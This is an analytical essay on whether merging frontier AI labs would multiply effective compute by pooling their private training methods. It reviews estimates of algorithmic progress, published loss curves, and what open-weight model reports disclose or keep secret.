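# Pooling AI labs' proprietary training methods as a gain in effective compute

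## The argument for pooling AI labs' methods

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They compete, and each keeps its own chips and unpublished training methods. Since 2024, Americans have openly discussed merging such companies into one state-backed programme. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho (2025) recount in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI.

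A merged project of this kind would have its members' chips and their researchers' knowledge of how to train a good model on them, including which data to use, how to build the network, and how to keep a long training run from going wrong. Most writing about merged projects deals with the chips, but the argument for pooling methods is that the knowledge could be worth more.

### From chips to models

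Current AI models are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a training program adjusts step by step. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good score.

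In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that models are trained to code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants in the reinforcement learning stage, which does not affect pretraining loss. A lab can therefore have a valuable private method in either stage, but comparing two labs' pretraining losses shows only the effect of their pretraining methods.

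Both stages consist of arithmetic. The size of a training run is its training compute, the number of additions and multiplications it takes, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Berg and Ho put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3, from 2025, at around 4 × 10^26.

More compute pays for a larger network and more text to train it on, and both bring the errors down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much this helps. They merged the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability score. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. Within a family the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

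capability = k × log(C) + b

Here C is training compute and k is the slope, which averaged 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a bit more than a third of the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The slope is uncertain (it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families), but its exact value matters less than the fact that each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

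The other term, b, takes in whatever makes one recipe better than another at the same compute. Because compute enters through a logarithm, raising b by some amount has exactly the same effect as multiplying C by some factor. Call that factor A, the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed reference recipe. The formula then becomes capability = k × log(C × A) plus a constant, and the product inside the logarithm is effective compute:

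E = C × A

Doubling the chips and doubling the efficiency of the methods are interchangeable here, which is what allows anyone to compare the two at all.

A single method's contribution to A is its compute multiplier, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls the "compute-equivalent gain". A method has a multiplier of f if training with it on C/f operations matches training without it on C operations. With a multiplier of 2, a lab can get the same model with half the compute, or keep the compute and train as if it had twice as much. "Method" in this sense covers the design of the network, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers after each step) and the split of compute between a bigger network and more data. In what follows, it also covers data pipelines and the software that runs the training.

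Better chips raise C but not A, because they provide more operations per dollar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which only A changes. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024.

### The chip gain and the pooling gain

Whether a merger helps depends on what it has to beat, and that is the strongest lab carrying on alone. With the subscript 1 for that lab, the merged project's advantage splits in two:

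E_pool / E_1 = (C_pool / C_1) × (A_pool / A_1)

The left-hand factor is the chip gain, the compute the merged project can use divided by the compute of the largest single lab. (For simplicity, this treats the largest lab as also the most capable, though it may not be.) The right-hand factor is the pooling gain, which compares the best recipe anyone could build from all the labs' methods with the most capable lab's own recipe.

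Suppose the strongest lab has 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 4, so its effective compute is 400. Two rivals have 60 and 40 units and efficiencies of 3 and 2. The merged project has 200 units, a chip gain of 2. Suppose also that the rivals, though less efficient overall, have two methods the leader lacks, which multiply efficiency by 1.5 and 1.2, and that both work alongside everything the leader already does. Efficiency rises from 4 to 7.2, a pooling gain of 1.8. The merged project has an effective compute of 1,440, or 3.6 times the leader's.

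Merging labs adds their chips together, while pooling their methods multiplies the effective compute of the combined chips. Since no rival has more chips than the largest lab, merging three labs can at most triple the largest lab's compute. The multiplier from pooling methods, called the pooling gain, has no such limit. It can't fall below 1, because a merged project can always keep using the leader's recipe, and it equals 1 if the rivals know nothing the leader doesn't.

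One complication is that some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their multipliers grow with the size of the training run. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, a design where only part of the network works on each piece of text, multiplies effective compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10^25. The gain from pooling methods then depends on the gain from pooling chips, since a merged project trains at a larger scale than any of its members did. A clean way to separate the two is to compare the pooled recipe with the leader's recipe at the merged project's scale, and to credit the chips with whatever the leader's own methods gain from the extra size. Scale dependence also means that a small lab's idea might be worth a lot on the merged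 project's hardware even if it was nearly useless on the lab's own.

### Six premises

Nobody seems to have set the argument out in full. It needs something like the following.

1. Methods add as much to effective compute as hardware does. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of the next few years, assume that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more compute. That makes methods a big enough thing to be worth pooling. It doesn't say how much of the big thing the strongest lab is missing, and that lab already has a large part of it.

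2. Much of what labs know is secret. The leader gets published methods for free. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that key algorithmic secrets were now proprietary, where a couple of years earlier labs had published them. The remark is a footnote to *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*.

3. Labs know different things. Secrecy doesn't guarantee this. Five labs with similar chips and similar problems can each discover the same trick and each guard it from four rivals that already have it. The share of labs' private methods that rivals have already matched is the overlap, and if the overlap is total the pooling gain is 1. There is a hint that it isn't. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test and fell short on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They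 call this weak evidence that the labs optimise for different things. It is weaker still as evidence about knowledge, since Anthropic may know how to train on images and have put its effort elsewhere.

4. The methods can be combined. Two fixes for the same inefficiency are worth little more than one. When Gundlach and colleagues put together a set of improvements that they had tested singly, the total came to 7.9, where multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

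5. The knowledge transfers within useful time. Some methods fit on a page. Others are tacit knowledge, the kind that lives in people's experience and is hard to write down, such as a feel for when a training run is about to fail. A merger does bring the people along, but they arrive with different code, different data and different habits.

6. The knowledge would not spread anyway. Researchers change employers, and labs work out what their rivals did. If the leader would have picked up a method within six months regardless, the merger is worth six months' use of it.

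If all six premises hold, pooling methods could matter more than pooling chips. But the premises leave open the size of the gain from pooling methods, which would have to exceed the gain from pooling chips that Berg and Ho put at four to five times. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a 2x gain. With gains of that size, the strongest lab would have to be missing several good methods at once. For example, four methods worth 1.5x each would give about 5.1x if they didn't interfere with each other.

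Alternatively, a lab could be missing one very large method. The best historical candidate is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving to it from the previous standard design was worth a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of that year. If Google had kept it private and nobody else had found it, another lab would have gained more from a merger with Google through that one idea than through any plausible number of chips. Methods of that size are rare, though, and a lab that had one today would probably be the strongest lab already, in which case the method adds nothing to the pooling gain.

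The last two premises are also in some tension. Methods that are easy to hand over in a merger, such as a formula, a setting or a short piece of code, are also easy to leak, so they tend to reach the leader without a merger. If a method stays inside one lab for years, that is partly because it is hard to explain. The argument is strongest for knowledge between these extremes, which a team can teach within months once it is allowed to talk, but which a single departing employee can't carry away.

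### Who has made the argument

In a three-sentence argument in the LessWrong note *A small observation about the AI arms race*, the user kh imagines a world in which most leading labs have stopped publishing and have security good enough to prevent leaks. kh finds it "sort of plausible" that the "union" of these labs' insights would allow someone to train significantly more capable models than any single lab's insights. If the labs then decided to cooperate once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was close, capabilities could rise faster than anyone had expected.

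The note contains no numbers, and kh doubted that the thought was new. It does add a point about timing that is missing from the list of premises. The longer labs keep their methods apart, the more unshared knowledge builds up, and the larger the jump when they combine it. Better security at each lab therefore makes a later merger more valuable. But kh assumes the secrecy and the security, and by writing "union" also assumes that the insights differ and are compatible.

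Kokotajlo and colleagues describe such a merger in *AI 2027* (April 2025). In their scenario, the Chinese leadership nationalises the country's AI research in mid-2026. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent and share algorithmic insights, datasets and compute. At first the companies exchange only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already under way. By the end of the year they are sharing trained models and dividing tasks between data centres.

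Yet AI 2027 attaches no multiplier to the shared insights. In the same passage, China is "falling behind on AI algorithms" because its models are weaker, and by that point in the story AI models do a good part of the research. One of the two endings also includes an American merger. The President shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing "OpenBrain", the fictional leader, and sells it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, a 2.5-fold gain. Much of the rivals' staff joins as well, but the story attributes the resulting lead to compute, because brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips when AIs do all the research on both sides. If so, the case for pooling human know-how holds only until AIs do all the research.

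Aschenbrenner also expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, and wants the project to bring together the best scientists and every available GPU (the type of chip used to train AI models). His reasons are security against Chinese espionage, a sane chain of command and safety, not extra efficiency from combining the scientists' methods.

### What the studies of a merged project count

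The two studies that examine a merged project most closely do not count pooled methods among its benefits. Berg and Ho count chips, money and electrical power. Their definition of a national project includes consolidating private AI resources, "e.g. compute", but compute is the only such resource in their calculation.

The other is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They ask how a single project would change racing, the concentration of power and information security. They tentatively conclude that centralising is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power, and they stress how unsure they are. They reason that "amalgamating all western compute" would accelerate AGI development, but that bureaucracy, reduced innovation and Chinese countermeasures might slow it down.

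By "reduced innovation", Davidson and Hadshar mean that A might grow more slowly with fewer competing projects. They therefore count a slower flow of new methods as a cost of merging, but they don't count the pooling of existing methods as a benefit. Both effects could be real. Pooling would raise a merged project's A once, while weaker competition would slow its growth every year afterward, so a project that lasted long enough could lose more than it had gained.

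In a footnote to the LessWrong version of the study, Davidson and Hadshar define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. These options have very different effects on the pooling of methods. A government that closes the trailing labs and hands their data centres to the leader gets the full gain from their chips, but it gains from their methods only if it also transfers their staff and records.

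One commenter on that version argued that the speed-up from combined compute was doubtful, because teams with identical compute can progress at very different rates. The commenter attributed this to thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to collect data and how to debug training runs, and guessed that full consolidation would be more likely to slow AI down than speed it up. One author tentatively agreed. If labs with the same chips differ that much, then A varies a great deal between them, as the argument for pooling requires. But if the differences come from good management, a merged project can't acquire it by reading a rival's code, and may well lose some of it in the merger.

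## How fast training methods improve, and what the estimates measure

Testing the first premise, that methods add as much to effective compute as hardware does, requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, the growth of A over time. Researchers can't measure A from a finished model, so they pick a result, such as a particular loss or test score, and compare the training compute needed to reach it in different years.

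Published estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 2x to 60x a year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it comes from researchers holding different results fixed and comparing different models.

### Models up to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested 25 models themselves. This gave them the network size, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard text datasets for about 231 models.

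They began with a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training grows:

L = L_min + u/N^α + v/D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and D is the amount of training text. L_min is the error that remains however much a lab trains. The other two terms are the errors from using a finite network and a finite amount of text.

Ho and colleagues then also account for when a network was built. In their model, a network built in 2020 performs like a larger network built in 2015, and the ratio between the two sizes grows exponentially with the years between them. They treat training text the same way, so a given amount of text in 2020 is equivalent to a larger amount in 2015. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective network size (N) and effective text (D) add up. If better methods double each of these every 16 months, they double effective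 compute every 8 months.

The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. Two of the same researchers had earlier estimated 9 months for image recognition using a similar approach. Over the whole period, up to 2023, better methods contributed a lot to performance, but growth in compute contributed more.

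The estimate covers only pretraining, and it assumes that methods improve at a steady rate that is the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula, including some in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that newer methods get more out of each extra unit of compute. Those versions predicted models that weren't used to fit them almost as well as the preferred version, so the data are only weak evidence for steady improvement over improvement that depends on scale.

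### The Transformer and Chinchilla

Gundlach and colleagues challenged this estimate, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, by trying to find out where the gain came from. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which accounted for less than 10x. Going by the published literature, the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10x. Together these make less than 100x, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

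Much of it turned up when they trained models at several sizes. Before 2017 the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a passage one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the old design's loss falls as C^(−p) and the new one's as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the new design at C operations, the old one needs a number of operations proportional to C^(q/p). The compute multiplier is then

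f = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

which keeps growing as runs get bigger. If q/p were 1.2 (an invented figure), every tenfold increase in compute would raise the multiplier by about 1.6x. A method worth 2x at one scale would be worth 20x at a hundred thousand times the compute.

The second big item is the Chinchilla correction, named after a DeepMind model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that labs had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculated that correcting this cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by 2x to 4x at the scale of the largest models of the time. With the scale-dependent gains included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for 6,930x, most of it from the Transformer.

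Both changes have been public for years and every leading lab has them, so neither can contribute to a pooling gain.

If the challenge is right, progress at a small, fixed scale should look slower than 2.7x a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Six years of better data gave the same gain as 12.0x more compute, and better model recipes gave the same gain as 3.7x more. The two gains hardly interacted, so they multiply to about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year.

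Those runs were about two million times smaller than GPT-4's, and Patel and Han doubt that the split between data and models holds at the largest scale. Careful filtering of training text matters a lot for a small network because it has little capacity, whereas a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

They also point out that a compute multiplier can't express some improvements to models. Much of the work on network design went into keeping huge training runs from failing, because at large scale memory runs out or the adjustments to the network grow out of control. If the 2019 recipe breaks down at 10^25 FLOP, no amount of compute spent on it will match a newer recipe that works at that scale, so there is no multiplier to report. A private method that prevents such failures could be very valuable to a lab that lacks it, but its benefit wouldn't show up in an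 experiment at 10^19 FLOP.

### Estimates for the leading labs

By most estimates, training methods have improved faster since 2023 than before. This is despite the fact that labs already using the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction can't gain from them again and have to find other improvements.

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gain was about 4x a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of around 1.2x, sometimes of around 2x, and occasionally of around 10x. At his rate, two 2x multipliers or seven to eight 1.2x multipliers make up a year's progress. Amodei has seen figures that outsiders haven't, but he didn't derive the 4x. He contrasted it with an older figure of 1.68x a year from a study by his team, which he said didn't account for efficiency and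 hardware. His 4x may therefore include some gains from better chips, which belong in C.

Ho and colleagues (2025) merged 38 tests into a single capability score and found that the best available model's score rose by about 0.55 points a year. They used data on training compute to estimate how much of the rise came from bigger training runs and how much from better software. They concluded that, each year, reaching the same capability takes about one-sixth of the training compute it took the year before.

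The slope in the capability formula, 0.168, allows a rough check on the first premise. A sixfold gain in efficiency adds 0.168 × ln 6, or about 0.30 points, which is 55% of the yearly rise and close to the half that *AI 2027* assumes. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.4x a year.

The sixfold figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the slope used. If compute grows 4.4x a year and the score rises 0.55 points, software improves 3.5x a year with the steepest slope among the Llama families (0.20) and 22x with the shallowest (0.12).

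This is probably so much faster than 2.7x mainly because the two studies measure different things. The 2024 estimate used the loss of pretrained models, while the 2025 one used test scores of finished models, including the reasoning models that reinforcement learning made possible from late 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' objection is also weaker against the newer estimate, because Llama models are Transformers. The slope therefore already reflects how well Transformers use extra compute, and the 6x is a gain on top of that.

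Other methods can still depend on scale, which complicates labs' own figures. Davidson uses made-up numbers to illustrate what he thinks is the usual procedure. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a gain of about 3x. But some of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was bigger. To exclude that part, the company would have to run the 2026 recipe at 10^25 FLOP too. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x.

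Davidson guesses that rumours of 10x a year come from the first kind of calculation. He is interested in whether AI systems could speed up AI research with a fixed stock of chips, so the smaller number is the right one for his purpose. The first kind of calculation may be a better guide to what rivals' methods are worth at a merged project's larger scale.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) that some estimates count gains twice. This is easy to do with scale-dependent methods. If a researcher measures the slope on models that already use such a method, the slope includes the part of the method's benefit that grows with size, and crediting that part to A counts it again. Multiplying Amodei's 4x by the growth in operations per dollar could also count gains twice, since both may include better chips.

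How much this inflates the figures depends on how much compute grows between measurements. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in labs' own numbers, because the labs probably compare recipes every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 2024 study's estimate, which spans 2012 to 2023 and draws on models that cover more than eight orders of magnitude of compute.

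*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60x per Year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, gives the highest estimates in the range, 16x to 60x per year. It measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some model has first reached it.

One commenter objected that the result depends on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. People widely believe that both companies used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that the same approach without those two models would give about what earlier studies had found.

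For example, suppose the best recipe in the field needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of capability, but a lab with a poor recipe gets there first, using 10^26 FLOP. Six months later, an efficient lab matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to reach that capability has dropped 20-fold, but the best recipe has improved only 2-fold. The remaining factor of 10 is the gap that already existed between the first lab's recipe and the best one.

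The commenter granted that the drop is real for anyone who starts from a model like Grok 3. So although the catch-up figures are a poor measure of how fast methods improve, they are some evidence that a lab can be near the front on capability while using much worse training methods than its rivals. If such a lab were the strongest because it had the most chips, it would gain a lot from pooling.

### The loss curves

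Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer all this from published models and test scores. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining results of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought it mattered more that labs use the measure for shared safety standards.

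The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it hasn't trained on, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. A model that was always certain and right would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

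In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 data points. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a standard scaling law, progress should slow instead, because each further step down in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

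Loss depends on effective compute, so a curve of loss over time can't separate C from A, and this bend doesn't show that algorithmic progress sped up sevenfold. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation, which gw calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its scaling problems, applied the improvements it had stored up, and then ran a few successively larger training runs with compute it already had. In that case, the bend comes from a backlog of delayed work, and A is not necessarily growing any faster than before.

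*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), also reports doubts about the measurement. One concern is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

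Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, and OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that, for this reason, only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their heights. The curves show that both labs' pretraining improved sharply in 2026. They don't show whether Anthropic's pretraining is better than OpenAI's, or by what multiplier, which someone estimating the gain from pooling would want to know. Testing both labs' models on the same text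 with a common unit, such as loss per character, would partly answer this. Converting a difference in loss into a difference in A would also require knowing how much compute each model used.

Pretraining loss also doesn't track what finished models can do. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply bigger.

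Anthropic's data also fit this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the same index, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although o3 had a worse loss. The scores come from tests with different set-ups, so small gaps mean little. For almost three years, then, comparing leading labs' base models would have missed most of what the labs learned about making better models.

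In 2026 the mismatch went the other way: loss fell much faster than before, while broad capability indices stayed on trend. Three METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, while a hard task may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a model could improve at prediction without improving as much at hard tasks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the researchers' note as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's usual research. Whatever the explanation, someone who computes A from loss would report a much larger jump in 2026 than someone who computes it from test scores.

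Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. His main evidence is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, and some of those models advanced the state of the art. xAI used around 4 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 the year before. If a lab can take the lead with a quarter of the compute or less, its methods must contribute a lot to capabilities.

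Kaplan's claim supports his own argument, in the same article, that training compute is no longer a good measure for setting the pace of AI development. But it fits with the other evidence. The 2025 study attributes a little over half of recent progress to software, using outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were too high for Claude models, as Kaplan says, the true share for methods would be larger.

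### A rate for the whole field

The first premise is therefore fairly well supported. Methods contributed somewhat less than compute to progress up to 2023, and probably half or more of progress since. But none of these rates measures how much the strongest lab's methods are missing.

For their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues needed each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. They took most of these figures from papers, so they mostly measured published progress. Patel and Han used only public recipes and public data and still found a 44x improvement in six years, all of which any lab could have had for free.

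The 2025 estimate includes the leading labs' closed models, and some of the 6x must come from methods they keep to themselves. Comparing the 6x with the 1.9x a year that Patel and Han found for public recipes doesn't isolate that part, because they measured small pretrained models, while the 6x comes from finished models at the frontier. Even a like-for-like comparison would only measure what the labs together hide from the public, including secrets they all share.

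The rates can be used to convert months of progress into effective compute. If the leader lacks methods equal to three months of the field's progress, gaining them would multiply its effective compute by about 1.3 at a rate of 2.7x a year, and by about 1.6 at 6x a year. For pooling to double the leader's effective compute, the leader would have to be missing 8.4 months' worth of methods at the slower rate, or 4.6 months' worth at the faster one.

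Suppose five equally good labs each improve their methods 6x in a year, and a tenth of each lab's progress (on a logarithmic scale) comes from methods that no other lab has. If those methods all work together, pooling them gives each lab a further gain of 6^0.4, or about 2x. If the private share is half, the gain is 36x, and if it is zero, there is no gain. An outsider who tracked the five labs' models would measure 6x a year in all three cases.

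## What labs keep secret and how long it stays secret

In the example of the five labs, the gain from pooling depends on how much of each lab's progress its rivals lack. The argument's second premise is that much of what labs know is secret. Outsiders can't check this directly at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can look at what other companies release. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually with a technical report on how the company built the model.

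The strongest lab can read those reports too, so a method published in one adds nothing to the pooling gain. Methods that companies leave out may still be secrets that only some labs hold.

### What open models reveal

The hardest thing to hide in an open-weight model is its architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing how its parts connect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network that has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. Much of the novelty is in attention, the mechanism that lets the network draw on earlier text. DeepSeek compresses what the network stores about that text. After a million tokens, the new model needs 27% as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce each further token. This saves computation when running the model, which also helps reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate long answers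 to learn from.

Outside researchers already build on published model designs. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for discarding unneeded parts of a model's input, uses the published layout of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, which has full attention in every fourth layer and a substitute that needs less compute in the others. *Complex KDA* (2026) extends Moonshot's attention design. Open architectures can also be very similar. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) compares the attention code of Qwen3 with that of Meta's Llama in a widely used public library. Apart from an optional setting that is off by default, Qwen3's code adds two lines and changes two others. Changes this small can matter a great deal in training, but rivals can copy them quickly.

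Some companies also publish their optimiser and hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a run. DeepSeek trained most of its larger model, V4-Pro, with the Muon optimiser. It used a momentum of 0.95 and a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, that peaked at 2.0 × 10^-4 and ended at a tenth of that. These settings suit one network at one size, and for the smaller V4-Flash the company chose a peak of 2.7 × 10^-4. A lab with a new design needs new settings, so it would probably learn more from a rival's procedure for finding them than from the settings themselves. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* similarly suggested that academics have probably published the basic components of smaller companies' innovations, but that the precise hyperparameters may be costly to find.

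Companies disclose much less about their data. DeepSeek says it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and that the text includes mathematics, code, web pages, long documents "and other high-quality categories". It also says it filtered out auto-generated pages, but it doesn't give the share of each category. Such partial disclosure is typical. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 criteria for how well developers document pretraining, and the 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of the criteria on average. Twenty-three of the 27 disclosed the amount of text, five explained how the developer obtained it, and none disclosed the mix of subjects or the training code. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, while Qwen's fell to 3 and then recovered to 5.

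Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, is at least as easy to keep private. A lab might have its best model write thousands of solutions to maths problems, keep the ones a checker confirms, and train the next model on them. An outsider who downloads that next model gets neither the checker nor the solutions.

In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better data helped much more than better model recipes did. If that result carries over to large models, secrecy about data matters a lot. Companies may keep their data sources secret because of copyright as well as rivalry, since naming them makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. xAI went to court to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. The district court refused an injunction, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according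 to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Reinforcement learning requires environments, each made up of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. One environment might be a program with a known bug, a virtual computer to fix it on, and tests that pass only once the bug is gone. DeepSeek discloses much of its training recipe. It trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. It also describes the platform on which it runs hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once. A rival that copied all this would still have to build its own tasks and scoring, which probably takes longer than copying the algorithm.

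Low-level software determines how much useful arithmetic a lab gets out of its chips. DeepSeek describes a program that overlaps calculation with the traffic between chips, so that the chips spend less time waiting for data. It also describes a mistake that labs can easily make without noticing, which is to restart unfinished answers from scratch after a hardware failure during reinforcement learning. Short answers are more likely to finish before a failure, so the batch ends up with too many of them and the model learns to write shorter answers. DeepSeek avoids this by logging every token and resuming from the log.

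Labs also have records of what failed. DeepSeek reports that one scheme for connecting layers often became unstable in deep networks, and that going back to a saved copy of the model after a sudden jump in the loss didn't prevent the next jump. But it had found fixes for both problems, and companies have less reason to write up ideas that led nowhere. Türkoğlu found 73 claims of novelty in a sample of 40 technical reports. Of these, 19 came with a controlled comparison that changed only the claimed improvement, and 34 came with no comparison. Türkoğlu also cites an earlier study in which Narang and colleagues retested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most didn't help.

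A lab that has tried a hundred published ideas at scale knows which ones worked, and that knowledge is valuable even though the ideas themselves are public. It raises A indirectly, by saving experiments, so A rises faster for the same research effort.

### How secrets spread

Publication spreads methods slowly, because a company usually describes a method only when it releases a model that uses it. By then the method is at least one training run old. Labs do adopt methods from each other's publications. DeepSeek, for example, stabilised V4's training partly by capping certain values inside the network, a technique it credits to OpenAI.

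Researchers can spread knowledge faster by changing employers, since they can describe last month's results on their first day at the new job. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. Researchers move between labs in all directions, and Meta hired many from its rivals in 2025. Several leading labs have their headquarters in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so those labs have to rely on trade-secret law to keep departing staff from sharing what they know.

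xAI tried to use it against OpenAI. In a suit filed in September 2025, it accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) recounts.

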